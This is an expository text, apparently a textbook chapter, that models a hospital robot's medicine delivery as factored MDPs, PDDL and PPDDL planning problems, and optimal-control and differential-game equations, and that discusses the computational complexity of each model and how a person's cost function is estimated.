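Listing every state soon becomes impractical. A factored MDP describes a state by the values of several variables. Each variable has its own rule for how it changes, which depends only on the variables that affect it.

The full office robot example from Boutilier and colleagues has six variables. The robot's location and the tidiness of the laboratory take five values each, and the other four variables, such as whether mail is waiting, are true or false, which gives 400 states. A complete table for the action of moving to the next room has 400 × 400 = 160,000 entries, but the factored description needs only 66 numbers. If the robot also hands over coffee whenever it is in the office carrying some, the variables affect one another more and the number rises to 118.

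The saving depends on how independently the variables change. If each variable depended on all the others and their changes were correlated, the factored description would be as long as the table. The notation also affects the description's length. If a machine sprays ten parts and each independently has a 0.9 chance of being painted properly, a description by variables needs ten numbers, whereas one that lists every joint outcome needs 1,024.

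RDDL, the Relational Dynamic Influence Diagram Language, is a language for writing factored MDPs and POMDPs. According to Wertheim and Brafman, it dates from the 2011 planning competition's track on uncertainty. The main rules of the medicine task look like this, with a prime marking a variable's next value:

```
delivered' = if (delivered | take-lift) then true
             else if (take-corridor) then Bernoulli(0.5)
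             else false;

minutes'   = if (delivered) then minutes
             else if (take-corridor) then minutes + 2
             else if (take-lift) then minutes + 3
             else minutes;
```

The clock needs only one extra rule here, but it multiplies the number of states a planner may have to consider. RDDL also lets one rule cover many objects. *pyRDDLGym* (2022) explains that RDDL's variables are templates, and a separate instance file lists the objects that fill them. A rule for delivering medicine to a patient would therefore work for a ward of any size.

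*Towards Plug'n Play Task-Level Autonomy for Robotics Using POMDPs and Generative Models* (2022) lists two of RDDL's gaps: it has no loops, and it does not support a random starting state. The second gap is inconvenient for the listening robot, whose task starts with a corridor that may be clear or blocked. The modeller would have to add an artificial first step that randomly sets the corridor's condition.

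### The cost of computing a policy

Researchers measure the difficulty of these problems by how the time or memory needed in the worst case grows with the length of the description. In the table below, "complete" means as hard as any problem in the class. PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with memory polynomial in that length. EXP contains the problems it can solve in exponential time, and NEXP contains the problems whose solutions it can check in exponential time.

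| Model | Limited number of steps | No limit on steps |
|---|---|---|
| MDP with listed states | Polynomial time | Polynomial time |
| Factored MDP | PSPACE-complete | EXP-complete |
| POMDP with listed states | PSPACE-complete | Undecidable |
| Two or more agents, each with partial information | NEXP-complete | Undecidable |

When the states are listed, the polynomial bound comes from linear programming, which finds the best values subject to one inequality for each state and action. Littman and colleagues note that this was too slow in practice and that most people used value iteration or policy iteration. Policy iteration computes the value of the current policy, switches every state to the action that now looks best, and repeats. In the medicine task, a robot that starts with the corridor needs only one switch, to the lift.

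Policy iteration can take exponentially many rounds, even when no action involves chance and no state has more than two actions. Zhong and Ye (2026) prove this in *Policy Iteration Is Not Polynomial for Deterministic Markov Decision Processes*. Whether policy iteration is always fast had been an open question in 1995. On such problems, a variant that changes the action only in the state with the largest improvement, and then recomputes the values, stays polynomial. The result should matter to few robot builders, because the bad cases use a discount factor extremely close to 1. With a fixed discount factor, ordinary policy iteration is polynomial too.

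Robust MDPs are a partial exception. Latha and colleagues show that solving them is as hard as solving simple stochastic games, in which two players take turns and chance also affects the outcome. Nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for those games.

The results for factored MDPs come from *The Computational Complexity of Probabilistic Planning*, in which Littman, Goldsmith and Mundhenk summarise their earlier work. These results are consistent with the polynomial bound for listed states, because an algorithm that is polynomial in the number of states can still take exponential time in the number of variables. A short description therefore does not make every task easy to solve.

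"Undecidable" means that no algorithm can answer the question correctly in every case. For a POMDP with no limit on steps, the question is whether some policy achieves more than a given value. A modeller who discounts future rewards can still approximate the best value as closely as they like, so the result is less serious for robotics than it sounds. If γ is 0.9 and no step earns more than 1, everything after the first 50 steps is worth at most about 0.05, so a planner can ignore it with a known bound on the error.

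Sources disagree about when finding a near-optimal policy for a POMDP is undecidable. Boutilier and colleagues report that it is undecidable even with discounting, but Madani, Hanks and Condon (2003), in *On the undecidability of probabilistic planning and related stochastic optimization problems*, limit the result to objectives without discounting. An example without discounting, which Fijalkow and colleagues recall, is that no algorithm can always tell whether the best chance of eventually reaching a target is above two thirds or below one third.

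They also find a class of POMDPs for which an algorithm can approximate this chance. In these models, an agent that knows the current state will also know the next one after it acts and sees the result. A task with a corridor that stays open or blocked all day belongs to this class, because the hidden fact never changes. If the corridor's condition changes at random between attempts, the task falls outside the class. Such a task may still be easy, as the listening robot's was, but the theorem doesn't cover it.

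### What is awkward to write

The usual form of an MDP assumes that every action takes one unit of time. This did not matter in the medicine task, because the minutes were counted as costs. With discounting, the assumption can change the decision. Suppose the robot earns 1 for delivery, γ is 0.9, and the corridor is passable 90 per cent of the time. If γ applies once per action, the lift is worth 0.90 and the corridor 0.89. If it applies once per minute, the lift is worth 0.73 and the corridor 0.79. To account for durations, the modeller can split each action into one-minute steps, with extra states such as "one minute into the lift ride", but then has to add more states for anything else the robot may do during the ride.

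The usual MDP includes outside changes, such as those a person causes, in the robot's own transition probabilities. If the nurse has a 10 per cent chance of leaving during a corridor attempt, the transition table gains a row, with probability 0.05, in which the robot gets through and finds nobody. That number mixes a belief about the building with a belief about the nurse. The modeller can keep the two beliefs separate by describing actions and outside events separately, but must then specify how they combine. Boutilier and colleagues give the example of a glass of water on a table. The water spills if the robot lifts one side of the table or if something else lifts the other side. If both sides rise together, the glass stays upright, which neither description would predict on its own.

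If the nurse also makes decisions, the model needs a combined action for every pairing of the robot's and the nurse's actions, so three actions each makes nine. The number grows exponentially with the size of the team. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) gives an example in which ten agents have about two million times as many combined actions as one agent has alone. Planning is harder still when the robot and the nurse share a goal but see different things. *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (2013) proves that no polynomial-time algorithm can solve every problem of this kind, even with only two agents and a limited number of steps.

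Continuous motion fits poorly into an MDP. Distance and speed in the last 2 metres can take infinitely many values, so a finite MDP has to divide them into cells. RDDL accepts continuous variables, but time still advances in steps, and according to *Using Experience Classification for Training Non-Markovian Tasks* (2023), the leading MDP planners at the time did not support continuous variables.

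It is also hard to get human-readable reasons out of an MDP. If the nurse asks why the robot took the lift, the MDP yields only two numbers, 3 minutes and 3.5. The nurse wants the reason behind them, which is that the corridor is often blocked. That information is in the transition probabilities, and someone has to trace the numbers back to it. This is easy with two states but harder in a large task, where each value averages over many possible futures.

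Factored descriptions help here. In the office example, the table for whether a coffee request is still waiting after a delivery attempt has 20 rows, but Boutilier and colleagues reduce it to three rules. One rule is that an attempt succeeds 95 per cent of the time if the robot has coffee and is in the user's office. An action's indirect effects are more difficult to describe, and *Elaboration Tolerant Representation of Markov Decision Process* (2019) names them as a weakness of RDDL.

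An MDP also doesn't have to state what an action requires. Boutilier and colleagues treat such preconditions as a convenience for the planner, since the model can let the agent attempt any action in any state and record that nothing happens if the requirements aren't met. If the lift worked only with a keycard, the MDP could represent this with a row in which a robot without a card presses the button and stays at the store. A reader would have to infer from that row that the robot stayed because it had no card.

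## Writing the task in a planning language

A planning language lets an engineer state what an action requires. In PDDL, if the engineer adds `(has-card)` to the conditions of the lift action, the planner will never send a robot without a card to the lift. If the nurse asks why the robot took the corridor, the unmet condition explains it. But the language cannot express the 0.5 probability attached to the corridor, and this limitation adds an average of one minute to each trip in the medicine task.

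### A domain file and a problem file

In *PDDL*, the language's first manual, Ghallab, Howe and colleagues (1998) aimed to describe only the "physics" of a task, without advice on how to search for a plan. A PDDL model therefore represents an agent's beliefs and goals but not how well the agent reasons with them.

The domain file declares the types of object, the predicates and the action schemas. A predicate is a statement with blanks, such as "the robot is at ?p", which becomes a fact when an object fills the blank. An action schema is a pattern for many actions. Its precondition gives what must be true beforehand, and its effect gives what becomes true or false. Here is the medicine task, with the domain file first and the problem file after it:

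```
(define (domain delivery)
  (:requirements :strips :typing :action-costs)
  (:types place)
  (:predicates (at ?p - place) (corridor ?a ?b - place) (lift ?a ?b - place))
  (:functions (total-cost) - number)
  (:action take-corridor :parameters (?a ?b - place)
    :precondition (and (at ?a) (corridor ?a ?b))
    :effect (and (not (at ?a)) (at ?b) (increase (total-cost) 2)))
  (:action take-lift :parameters (?a ?b - place)
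    :precondition (and (at ?a) (lift ?a ?b))
    :effect (and (not (at ?a)) (at ?b) (increase (total-cost) 3))))

(define (problem medicine-run) (:domain delivery)
  (:objects store nurse - place)
  (:init (at store) (corridor store nurse) (lift store nurse) (= (total-cost) 0))
  (:goal (at nurse)) (:metric minimize (total-cost)))
```

The robot already carries the medicine, so reaching the nurse completes the delivery. The `:requirements` line lists the language features the file uses, so a planner that doesn't support one of them can reject the file immediately. Each action adds its minutes to `total-cost`.

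The IPC-2008 planning competition's rules for action costs do not allow negative costs, and the competition itself accepted only whole numbers. *PDDL support*, a planner's documentation page, gives the same limits. For a lift that takes 2.5 minutes, the engineer would have to count in half-minutes, with 5 for the lift and 4 for the corridor.

The `:init` line holds the agent's beliefs about the present, and the action schemas hold its beliefs about how the world changes. The objective is in `:goal` and `:metric`, but it is not entirely separate from the rest, because a metric can refer only to quantities that the actions track. *PDDL2.1* (Fox and Long 2011, first published in 2003) gives a vehicle domain that tracks fuel. A problem file can specify that the plan should use the least fuel, but it cannot specify the shortest distance until someone edits the domain. Similarly, an engineer who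 wanted the robot to pass as few sleeping patients as possible would have to change the action schemas, even though the building and the robot's abilities had stayed the same.

### From one state to the next

A state is the set of facts that are true. Write pre(a) for the facts that action a requires, add(a) for those it makes true and del(a) for those it makes false. For actions as simple as these, the state-transition function is:

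γ(s, a) = (s \ del(a)) ∪ add(a) if pre(a) ⊆ s, and undefined otherwise

The medicine task starts in the state {at store, corridor store nurse, lift store nurse}. Taking the corridor removes "at store", adds "at nurse" and leaves the other two facts unchanged. A plan is valid if each action's precondition holds when the action is taken and the goal holds at the end. Nebel also defines the meaning of an action as a function from states to states, so every action has exactly one outcome.

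Facts that are not listed in an effect stay the same. This keeps descriptions short, because the corridor action does not have to include the fact that the lift is still there afterwards. It also means that nothing changes unless the robot acts, so the nurse can never walk to another bed. A hospital ward meets few of the assumptions of classical planning, which Speck (2022) lists in *Symbolic Search for Optimal Planning with Expressive Extensions* as a single agent and an environment that is fully observable, static, discrete, deterministic and fully known.

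Under the closed-world assumption, a planner treats every fact missing from `:init` as false. If the engineer forgets `(lift store nurse)`, the planner behaves as if the building had no lift. The robot in the example also has no way back, because `(corridor store nurse)` covers only one direction. Fox and Long note that the modeller has to list both directions explicitly. *Toward Secure and Reliable PDDL Formalization of Large Language Models* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes how a language model can make this kind of mistake by getting the package, truck and destination right but omitting one connection between two locations, which leaves a well-formed problem with no solution.

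The closed-world assumption also prevents the file from expressing uncertainty about the current state. An engineer who doesn't know whether the lift is working must either state that it works or leave that fact out, which means that it doesn't work. The 1998 manual offered a flag, `:open-world`, under which a missing fact was not necessarily false. A related flag gave "not" its full logical meaning, but the manual disclaimed responsibility for the outcome if a domain combined that flag with rules for deriving facts from other facts. Some planning languages have explicit operators for belief, but an ordinary PDDL file contains only plain facts.

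### Why the planner takes the corridor

Given these two files, a cost-optimal planner chooses the corridor, which has a cost of 2, over the lift, which has a cost of 3. The planner compares the costs correctly using a wrong model of the corridor.

Ghallab and colleagues point out that preconditions are much more expressive than effects. Unlike a precondition, an effect cannot contain "or", so the engineer could not have written in this language that the corridor leads either to the nurse or back to the store, let alone that each outcome has a probability of 0.5.

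Because the planner returns the same plan after every failure, the robot averages 4 minutes per trip instead of 3, and one trip in eight takes at least 8 minutes. But half of the trips take only 2 minutes, so someone who watched a few might think the robot was choosing well.

The engineer could have the robot delete `(corridor store nurse)` from its facts after a failure. The robot would then take the lift on its second attempt and average 3.5 minutes, but only because its facts wrongly implied that the corridor no longer existed.

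Another workaround is to enter the corridor's average travel time, 4 minutes, in the file. The planner then picks the lift, which is faster on average. But this number combines a belief about the corridor with a decision to judge routes by their average, and a reader of the file can't separate the two. With a deadline of two and a half minutes, a planner using this number would wrongly reject the corridor as too slow.

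### Size and reuse

A model that tracks which of 30 patients have had today's medicine needs 30 yes-or-no facts, which give 2³⁰, or about 1.07 billion, possible states. The PDDL file lists only the facts that are true at the start, and one action schema covers giving medicine to any patient.

Edelkamp, Fink and colleagues (2026), in *Intermediate Results on the Complexity of STRIPS¹₁*, picture the states as the corners of a cube with one dimension for each fact. An action that changes a single fact moves the state along an edge. With n facts, an action with one precondition and one effect covers 2ⁿ⁻² of these moves. With 30 facts, an action that takes a line or two to write covers about 268 million moves.

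Counting every combination can make a short description seem to save more than it does. Thirty facts about which room a robot is in also have 2³⁰ combinations, but only 30 can occur because the robot can be in only one room at a time.

A hospital with more rooms needs a new problem file but can use the same action schemas. As written, though, those schemas would make every corridor take 2 minutes. In Fox and Long's vehicle domain, the `drive` action looks up the fuel needed between two cities, and the problem file gives the number for each pair. The delivery domain could look up minutes in the same way, which would make it usable in any building whose routes someone had timed.

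The short schemas can still create a lot of work for the planner. According to Fox and Long, many planners fill in the variables with objects before they search. Two places give four versions of `take-corridor`, including two that go from a place to itself, and 100 places give 10,000. One of Fox and Long's `drive` actions has five parameters, for the vehicle, the start, the destination, and the fuel level before and after. With 100 objects for each parameter, it would have ten billion versions. Most would have preconditions that can never hold, and a planner that avoids generating those versions saves a great deal of memory.

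### What the extensions add

PDDL has had conditional effects since 1998. In `(when P E)`, effect E happens only if P was true before the action, and the agent can carry out the action either way. In the manual's example, moving a briefcase also moves whatever is inside it. For the hospital robot, a conditional effect could move the medicine only if it is on board, so one travel action would serve both full and empty trips. Nebel proves that modellers cannot always remove conditional effects without greatly lengthening the plans or the description.

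Costs that depend on the situation are harder to write. The general rules for action costs allow them inside conditional effects, but the 2008 competition did not. If a lift took 3 minutes normally and 5 during visiting hours, the description would have needed two lift actions. If five independent circumstances each affected the time, it would have needed 32. Speck notes that MDPs have long had a standard, concise way to write such costs, while classical planning commonly uses constant costs, which may make the description exponentially larger.

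PDDL 2.1, which Fox and Long developed for the 2002 competition, added numbers and durations. With numbers, an action can require at least 10 units of battery charge and then use them up. An action's parameters still can't be numbers, because the action would then have infinitely many versions. Fox and Long give the example of flying at a chosen altitude, which the modeller can write only with a finite list of altitudes. The robot's speed in the last 2 metres would need a similar list.

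Numbers also make it possible to write an objective for which there is no optimal plan. Fox and Long consider a metric that rewards fuel left in the tank, in a domain where vehicles can refuel without limit. Refuelling once more then improves any plan, even if the extra fuel does nothing to help the vehicles arrive.

With durations, the lift action becomes:

```
(:durative-action take-lift :parameters (?a ?b - place)
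  :duration (= ?duration 3)
  :condition (and (at start (at ?a)) (over all (lift ?a ?b)))
  :effect (and (at start (not (at ?a))) (at end (at ?b))))
```

The lift must now be available for the whole ride, and the robot is at neither place during it. Actions can overlap, so a nurse could prepare a patient while the robot travels. Fox and Long do not let one action use a value at the exact moment another changes it. If the nurse's action ends by unlocking a door, a robot action that needs the door unlocked must start slightly later. The planner schedules both actions on the assumption that the nurse will follow the plan. Quantities change in jumps in this part of the language, so the modeller deducts a ride's battery use at the start and adds the gain from charging at the end. Fox and Long describe continuous change as a further level of the language, and other work, including PDDL+, adds processes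 and events that start by themselves.

PDDL 2.2 followed in 2004. IPC-2008's *PDDL papers*, which lists what each version contains, describes two additions: facts that a planner derives from other facts, and facts that become true or false at a set time. The second kind can represent a nurse who goes off duty at minute 10 or a medicine that expires. It can't represent a nurse who might leave at any moment, because the file has to give the time.

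PDDL 3 lets the modeller put conditions on the whole course of a plan, as well as on its final state. For example, a single constraint can say that no sample may wait more than 10 minutes. An MDP needs a separate timer for this rule, and a PDDL 3 planner still has to keep track of the time. In basic classical planning, as Speck points out, the goal is a hard constraint that a plan either achieves or doesn't, even when an agent lacks the resources to achieve all its goals. PDDL 3 also has preferences, which a plan may violate for a penalty. Suppose the corridor passes a room of sleeping patients, and the engineer adds a preference for avoiding it, with a penalty of 2 minutes. The corridor then scores 2 + 2 = 4 and the lift 3, so the planner chooses the lift. This choice still doesn't take blockages into account.

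The 0.5 finally gets a place in PPDDL, which Younes and Littman (2004), in *PPDDL1.0*, created for the first competition in planning under uncertainty:

```
(:action take-corridor :parameters (?a ?b - place)
  :precondition (and (at ?a) (corridor ?a ?b))
  :effect (and (decrease (reward) 2)
               (probabilistic 0.5 (and (not (at ?a)) (at ?b)))))
```

With the remaining probability of 0.5, the robot loses the 2 minutes and stays where it was. Younes and Littman define the meaning of a PPDDL file as an MDP, so the solution is a policy. The best policy is again to take the lift.

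*The First Probabilistic Track of IPC* describes PPDDL as an extension of the first two levels of PDDL 2.1, which have numbers but not durations, so the modeller gains probabilities but can't use the durative lift action above. The paper's "Bomb and Toilet" problem starts with the bomb in one of two packages at random, and RDDL has no direct way to write a random start. *Probabilistic Effects*, which describes the same language, adds that the modeller can nest conditional and probabilistic effects in any order, and that this can make some descriptions exponentially shorter.

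PPDDL still organises everything by action, which is awkward when many things change by themselves. If each of 30 patients might call for help at any moment, every action of the robot would have to list those 30 chances among its effects. In RDDL, which a timeline in pyRDDLGym's *RDDL Lab AAAI 2024 Part 1* (2024) dates to 2010, one rule for "patient is calling" covers all the patients, whatever the robot does.

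### How hard it is to find a plan

Bylander proved in *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning* (1994) that deciding whether a plan exists is PSPACE-complete when each state is a finite list of yes-or-no facts. The corresponding problem for factored MDPs with no limit on steps is EXP-complete, which is at least as hard. Leaving out probabilities may therefore make the worst case easier, but even then no planner can solve every such task in polynomial time unless P equals PSPACE.

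Part of the difficulty is that even the shortest plan can be very long. For example, 30 facts can represent the digits of a binary number that the agent can only increase by 1. This task can be described with 30 actions, one for each digit that can switch from 0 to 1, but the shortest plan for getting from all zeros to all ones has 1,073,741,823 steps.

A planner nevertheless needs little memory to find out whether such a plan exists. Bylander's procedure looks for a midpoint state that the agent can reach from the start in half the steps, and from which it can reach the goal in the other half. It then splits each half the same way. With 30 facts, about 30 rounds of halving are enough, so the procedure needs to store only about 30 states at once. But it may take an extremely long time, because it tries every state as a midpoint in every round.

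The problem stays PSPACE-complete even if every action has only two preconditions, both positive, and two effects. Bylander's result concerns the hardest tasks one can write with such actions, and a particular domain may be much easier. For example, both actions in the medicine task have this form, leaving aside the action cost, but finding a route through a building is an easy shortest-path problem.

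If actions can only make facts true, a plan never needs more steps than there are facts, and deciding whether a plan exists is NP-complete. The decision takes polynomial time if instead each action has only positive preconditions and a single effect, which covers a slightly modified version of the classic block-stacking puzzle. Neither restriction suits a moving robot, because each move makes one fact about its location false and another true. Requiring a short plan can also make the problem harder. With one positive precondition and one positive effect per action, deciding whether any plan exists takes polynomial time, but deciding whether one exists within a given number of steps is NP-complete.

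Edelkamp and colleagues study planning with actions that have one precondition and one effect, either of which may be negative. They leave open whether this problem is in NP. Using a program that solves logic puzzles, they proved that the maximum length of a shortest plan is 29 actions with 5 facts and 39 with 6. The proof for 6 facts took about two weeks on one processor core. If this maximum grows only polynomially with the number of facts, the problem is in NP.

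Planners can find long plans in practice. For a benchmark, Jiang and colleagues ran Fast Downward, a widely used planner, on automatically generated problems and kept those the planner solved within a fixed budget. Almost 97,000 of these had between 31 and 40 objects, and half of their plans were longer than 86 steps. Many problems of that size are therefore manageable, but the success rate can't be calculated from the benchmark because it leaves out the problems the planner failed to solve.

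Helmert proved in 2002 that planning with unrestricted numbers is undecidable. Helal and Lakemeyer (2025) explain the proof in *Simple Numeric Planning with Two Variables is Decidable*. It represents an abacus program, a simple kind of program that stores whole numbers in registers, as a planning task. The task has one numeric variable for each register, and yes-or-no facts that track which command comes next. Two registers are enough to imitate any computer program, so a planner that could always tell whether a plan exists could also tell whether any program ever finishes, which no algorithm can do.

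In simple numeric planning, actions add fixed amounts to variables, and conditions compare weighted sums of variables with constants. Gnad et al. (2023) proved that this problem is undecidable even with two numeric variables and one yes-or-no fact. They also used such tasks to express the Collatz conjecture, which concerns a sequence that halves even numbers and replaces an odd number n with 3n + 1. Helal and Lakemeyer have since shown that, without any facts, the problem is decidable with two numeric variables but undecidable with three. The one-variable case was already known to be decidable.

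A model of a robot with a battery level, a clock and a single yes-or-no fact therefore belongs to an undecidable class if both numbers can grow without limit. But a real battery has a maximum charge, and a shift has an end. If the model counts charge and time in whole units up to those limits, it has finitely many states, and a planner can search them all. The `total-cost` in the medicine task doesn't make planning undecidable either, because it appears in no precondition or goal and so cannot affect which plans are valid.

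## Writing the task as differential equations

A robot's speed changes continuously, so a PDDL model has to replace it with a list of allowed speeds. A differential equation can describe it directly. The general form of a controlled differential equation is

x′ = f(x, u)

where x is the state, u is the control (whatever the agent does at that moment) and x′ is the rate at which the state changes. The prime marks a rate of change here, whereas in an MDP it marks the next state. The objective is a running cost g(x, u), added up over time by an integral.

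f represents the agent's beliefs about how the world works, the starting value of x represents its belief about the present, and g represents its goal. The lecture notes *LQR* treat the best-known case, which has linear equations and quadratic costs, as an MDP with continuous states and actions.

### The last 2 metres

Let x be the robot's distance from the nurse in metres, and suppose the robot can choose its velocity directly, so that x′ = u. A negative u brings it closer. The robot tries to minimise the integral of x² + 4u² over time, which penalises being far away and moving fast. The factor of 4 means that moving at 1 m/s adds the same penalty per second as being 2 metres away.

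The best policy comes from the Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman equation, the continuous counterpart of the Bellman equation. Let V(x) be the lowest total cost from distance x onwards, which the lecture notes *Continuous-time Optimal Control* call the optimal cost-to-go. If the robot holds its speed for a short time h, the Bellman equation reads:

V(x) = min over u of [ (x² + 4u²)h + V(x + uh) ]

When h is very small, V(x + uh) is almost exactly V(x) + uh · dV/dx. Subtracting V(x) from both sides and dividing by h gives the Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman equation for this task:

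0 = min over u of [ x² + 4u² + u · dV/dx ]

The bracket is smallest when u is −(dV/dx)/8. We can guess that V has the form px². Then u is −px/4 and the bracket becomes x² − p²x²/4, which is zero when p is 2 or −2. The total cost can't be negative, so p is 2, the value function is V = 2x², and the best control is u = −0.5x. *Analytical Optimal Control with the Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman Sufficiency Theorem* (Tedrake, 2009) checks guesses in the same way, by substituting a value function and a policy into the equation.

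The robot starts at 1 m/s, and its speed falls in proportion to the distance left. It is 0.74 metres away after 2 seconds and 0.1 metres away after about 6. Because it keeps slowing in this way, it never exactly arrives, so the engineer has to decide separately that 0.1 metres counts as arriving. If the objective were instead to minimise time, and the robot could drive at up to 1 m/s, it would go at full speed and arrive in exactly 2 seconds.

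The number 0.5 is called the gain. It depends on the robot's goal but not on all of its beliefs. Suppose the robot believed that its wheels slipped and delivered only 80 per cent of the commanded speed. The value function would rise to 2.5x², but the best command would still be −0.5x, so nobody could detect this belief from the robot's commands.

A real robot has inertia, so it can't change its speed instantly. The model can include this by making speed v part of the state, with x′ = v and v′ = u, so that the robot now controls its acceleration. If the cost is still x² + 4u², a robot that starts from rest overshoots the target by about 9 centimetres, which matters if the target is a person. The 4u² term now penalises acceleration, and no term penalises speed.

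When the equations are linear and the costs are quadratic, the value function stays short as the state grows. With 12 state variables, it has 78 coefficients, which standard software finds quickly. Without that structure, an engineer may have to compute the value function on a grid, which would have 10²⁴ points with 100 points for each of the 12 variables.

### A limit on speed

The robot passes the 1-metre mark at 0.5 m/s. If the hospital limits it to 0.3 m/s within 1 metre of a person, the model needs an explicit constraint, because a cost function only trades one goal against another.

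With the constraint, the best policy is unchanged until the robot is 1 metre away. The robot then drives at a steady 0.3 m/s until it is 0.6 metres away, where it returns to −0.5x, which is now within the limit. The total cost rises only from 8 to about 8.07, and the robot reaches 0.1 metres after 6.3 seconds. An engineer could also meet the limit by raising the weight on u² from 4 to about 11.1, but this would slow the whole approach, and the robot would take 10 seconds to reach 0.1 metres.

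*Robots that Learn to Safely Influence via Prediction-Informed Reach-Avoid Dynamic Games* (2024) builds such limits into the value function. The engineer lists the states the robot must never enter. The value function is zero or below in exactly those states from which the robot can reach its target without entering a forbidden one, whatever the person does. For the medicine task, the forbidden states would have both a distance under 1 metre and a speed above 0.3 m/s, so the state would have to include speed.

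This method treats the person as an adversary who tries to make the robot fail. That is a cautious assumption for safety, but a nurse waiting for medicine will rarely behave that way, so the robot may be slower than it needs to be.

### When the nurse moves too

Now suppose the nurse also walks towards the robot. The distance changes through both their movements, so x′ = u₁ + u₂. The robot's cost is the integral of x² + 4u₁², and the nurse's is the integral of x² + 4u₂². This is a differential game, a type of model that Isaacs introduced in 1965.

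The usual solution is a Nash equilibrium, in which neither player can lower their own cost by changing only their own policy. To find it, suppose that the nurse's policy is u₂ = −kx. The robot's equation becomes:

0 = min over u₁ of [ x² + 4u₁² + (u₁ − kx) · dV/dx ]

With V = px², the robot's best control is −(p/4)x. The two players have the same costs, so we can look for an equilibrium in which both have the same gain, k = p/4. Substituting p = 4k gives 1 + 4k² − 16k² = 0, so k is 1/√12, or 0.289. Together they close the gap with a gain of 0.577, compared with 0.5 for the robot alone.

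The nurse's help speeds things up only a little, because the robot does less when someone else is doing part of the work. If the nurse used a gain of 0.5, the robot's best reply would be only 0.207. They would both do better by minimising the sum of their costs:

| Who moves, and how | Robot's gain | Combined gain | Seconds until 0.1 m apart | Robot's cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot alone | 0.5 | 0.5 | 6.0 | 8 |
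| Both, at the Nash equilibrium | 0.289 | 0.577 | 5.2 | 4.6 |
| Both, minimising the sum of their costs | 0.5 | 1 | 3.0 | 4 |

In this example, two movers who ignored each other would also use 0.5 each, so someone watching could not tell whether they were cooperating or unaware of each other.

Franceschi, Pedrocchi and Beschi (2023), in *Human–Robot Role Arbitration via Differential Game Theory*, review several experiments that favour the Nash equilibrium as the better description of how people behave. In one of them, six people shared the steering of a vehicle with a machine, and the non-cooperative model described their behaviour better than standard optimal control did. But Franceschi and colleagues point out that these experiments deliberately put people in non-cooperative situations, either by stopping them from communicating or by programming the machine not to cooperate. They think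 it reasonable to expect cooperation between partners who can talk to and trust each other, which would include many nurses and their colleagues.

In a game, the robot also needs a new kind of belief, an estimate of what the nurse will do, to work out its best reply. *Incomplete information about the partner affects the development of collaborative strategies* gives each player a controller derived from that player's own task and an observer that uses what the player senses to estimate the pair's state and the partner's actions. The controller's cost function then contains the goal, and the observer contains the beliefs about the partner.

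### Estimating how a person will move

In *Differential game theory for versatile physical human–robot interaction*, Li, Carboni and colleagues (2019) built a robot that estimates a person's control law, meaning their policy for turning errors into movement. Drnach and Ting (2019), in *Ask this robot for a helping hand*, describe the task, in which a person holds a handle on the robot's arm and moves it to a set target while the robot's motors push the same handle. The state is the hand's speed and its distance from the target.

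Li explains the estimate in ASME's *Game Theory Helps Robot Design*. The controller predicts how far the motors alone would move the handle and attributes the rest of the movement to the person. In the medicine task, if the robot drives at 0.289 m/s from 1 metre away and the gap closes at 0.577 m/s, the nurse must be contributing the other 0.289 m/s, which gives a gain of 0.289. If the nurse tires and this gain falls to 0.1, the robot's best reply rises to 0.41.

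Li and colleagues report that the two partners' controllers could identify each other precisely, the interaction was stable, and the pair completed the task with minimum effort. According to Drnach and Ting, the simulations included a person whose strategy changed slowly, as if regaining strength, and one whose strategy varied a lot, as it might after an injury. In the tests with people, the robot helped more when someone was too weak to finish the movement and began to compete as they improved. The participants were healthy, so these tests do not show that the method helps patients recover.

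*A Framework for Human-Robot-Human Physical Interaction Based on N-Player Game Theory* (Zou, Liu and colleagues, 2020) shows one way to program such adjustments, in a simulation of two people and a robot carrying an object. The total weight that the three partners put on errors is fixed, and the robot's weight is that total minus the people's weights. In the two-player medicine task, the total would be 2. If the nurse stopped caring about the distance, the robot's weight would rise from 1 to 2 and its gain to 0.707. If the nurse's weight rose above 2, the robot's would become negative, and the robot would benefit from keeping the nurse away.

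Help of this kind can make people do less. In *Guiding Co-Adaptation in Physically interacting Human-Robot Teams* (Flipse, 2021), 18 people shared a steering wheel with a robot. One version of the robot did less as the person did more, and the other matched the person's effort. Both improved performance over steering alone. The first version improved performance more, but people contributed less to the steering when they used it.

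*Model predictive game control for personalized and targeted interactive assistance* (Hafs, Farr and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest test among these studies. Thirty people followed a moving target by bending a wrist inside a robotic exoskeleton. The controller estimated how much weight each person put on position errors, with the weight on effort fixed at 1.

Ten participants alternated between active and passive periods of 60 seconds. The estimated weight rose to a plateau within about 15 seconds when they were active and fell quickly when they were passive. The other 20 each completed five assisted trials. Differences between people accounted for about 74 per cent of the variation in the estimates, so the method detects something stable about a person.

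It is less certain that this is the person's real cost function. The model's torque predictions were off by about 0.3 newton metres on average, mostly because they were too low. Hafs and colleagues say people's actual control strategy may differ significantly from the algorithm, and suggest adding the noise in human movement to the model.

### From a control law to a goal

Inverse differential games work backwards from how the players move to the costs they are minimising. The movement never determines the costs uniquely. For a robot moving alone with the cost qx² + ru², the best gain is the square root of q/r, so a gain of 0.5 shows only that r is four times q. The costs x² + 4u² and 10x² + 40u², for example, produce the same movement.

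Researchers usually deal with this by fixing one weight, as Hafs and colleagues did with effort. If someone's estimated weight on errors then doubles, they may care twice as much about accuracy or half as much about effort.

The missing scale matters when a robot tries to minimise the sum of its own cost and the nurse's. If the nurse's cost is x² + 4u₂², the robot and the nurse should share the movement equally. If it is 10x² + 40u₂², the robot should move ten times as fast as the nurse. We can't tell from the nurse's behaviour which cost is right, so someone has to decide how much the nurse's effort counts compared with the robot's.

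Bianchin, Lefringhausen and Hirche (2026), in *Online Bayesian Learning of Agent Behavior in Differential Games*, infer costs during the interaction. Their method relies on the Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman equation being linear in the unknown weights once the movements have been observed. In the two-player medicine task, one observation is enough to find the nurse's distance weight q if the effort weight is fixed at 4. At a distance of 1 metre, the nurse moves at 0.289 m/s and the gap closes at 0.577 m/s. The nurse's gain gives p = 4 × 0.289 = 1.155. The equation q + 4 × 0.289² − 2 × 1.155 × 0.577 = 0 then gives the correct weight, q = 1. An observer who ignored the robot's movement would use 0.289 in place of 0.577 and get a weight of one third.

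Real observations are noisy, so the method starts with a probability distribution over the weights and updates it with each new observation. Bianchin and colleagues tested it on two simulated games. The first had four state variables and two controls for each player. The method used the first 30 observations, taken 0.01 seconds apart, to predict the first player's later behaviour, and its average prediction closely followed the true controls.

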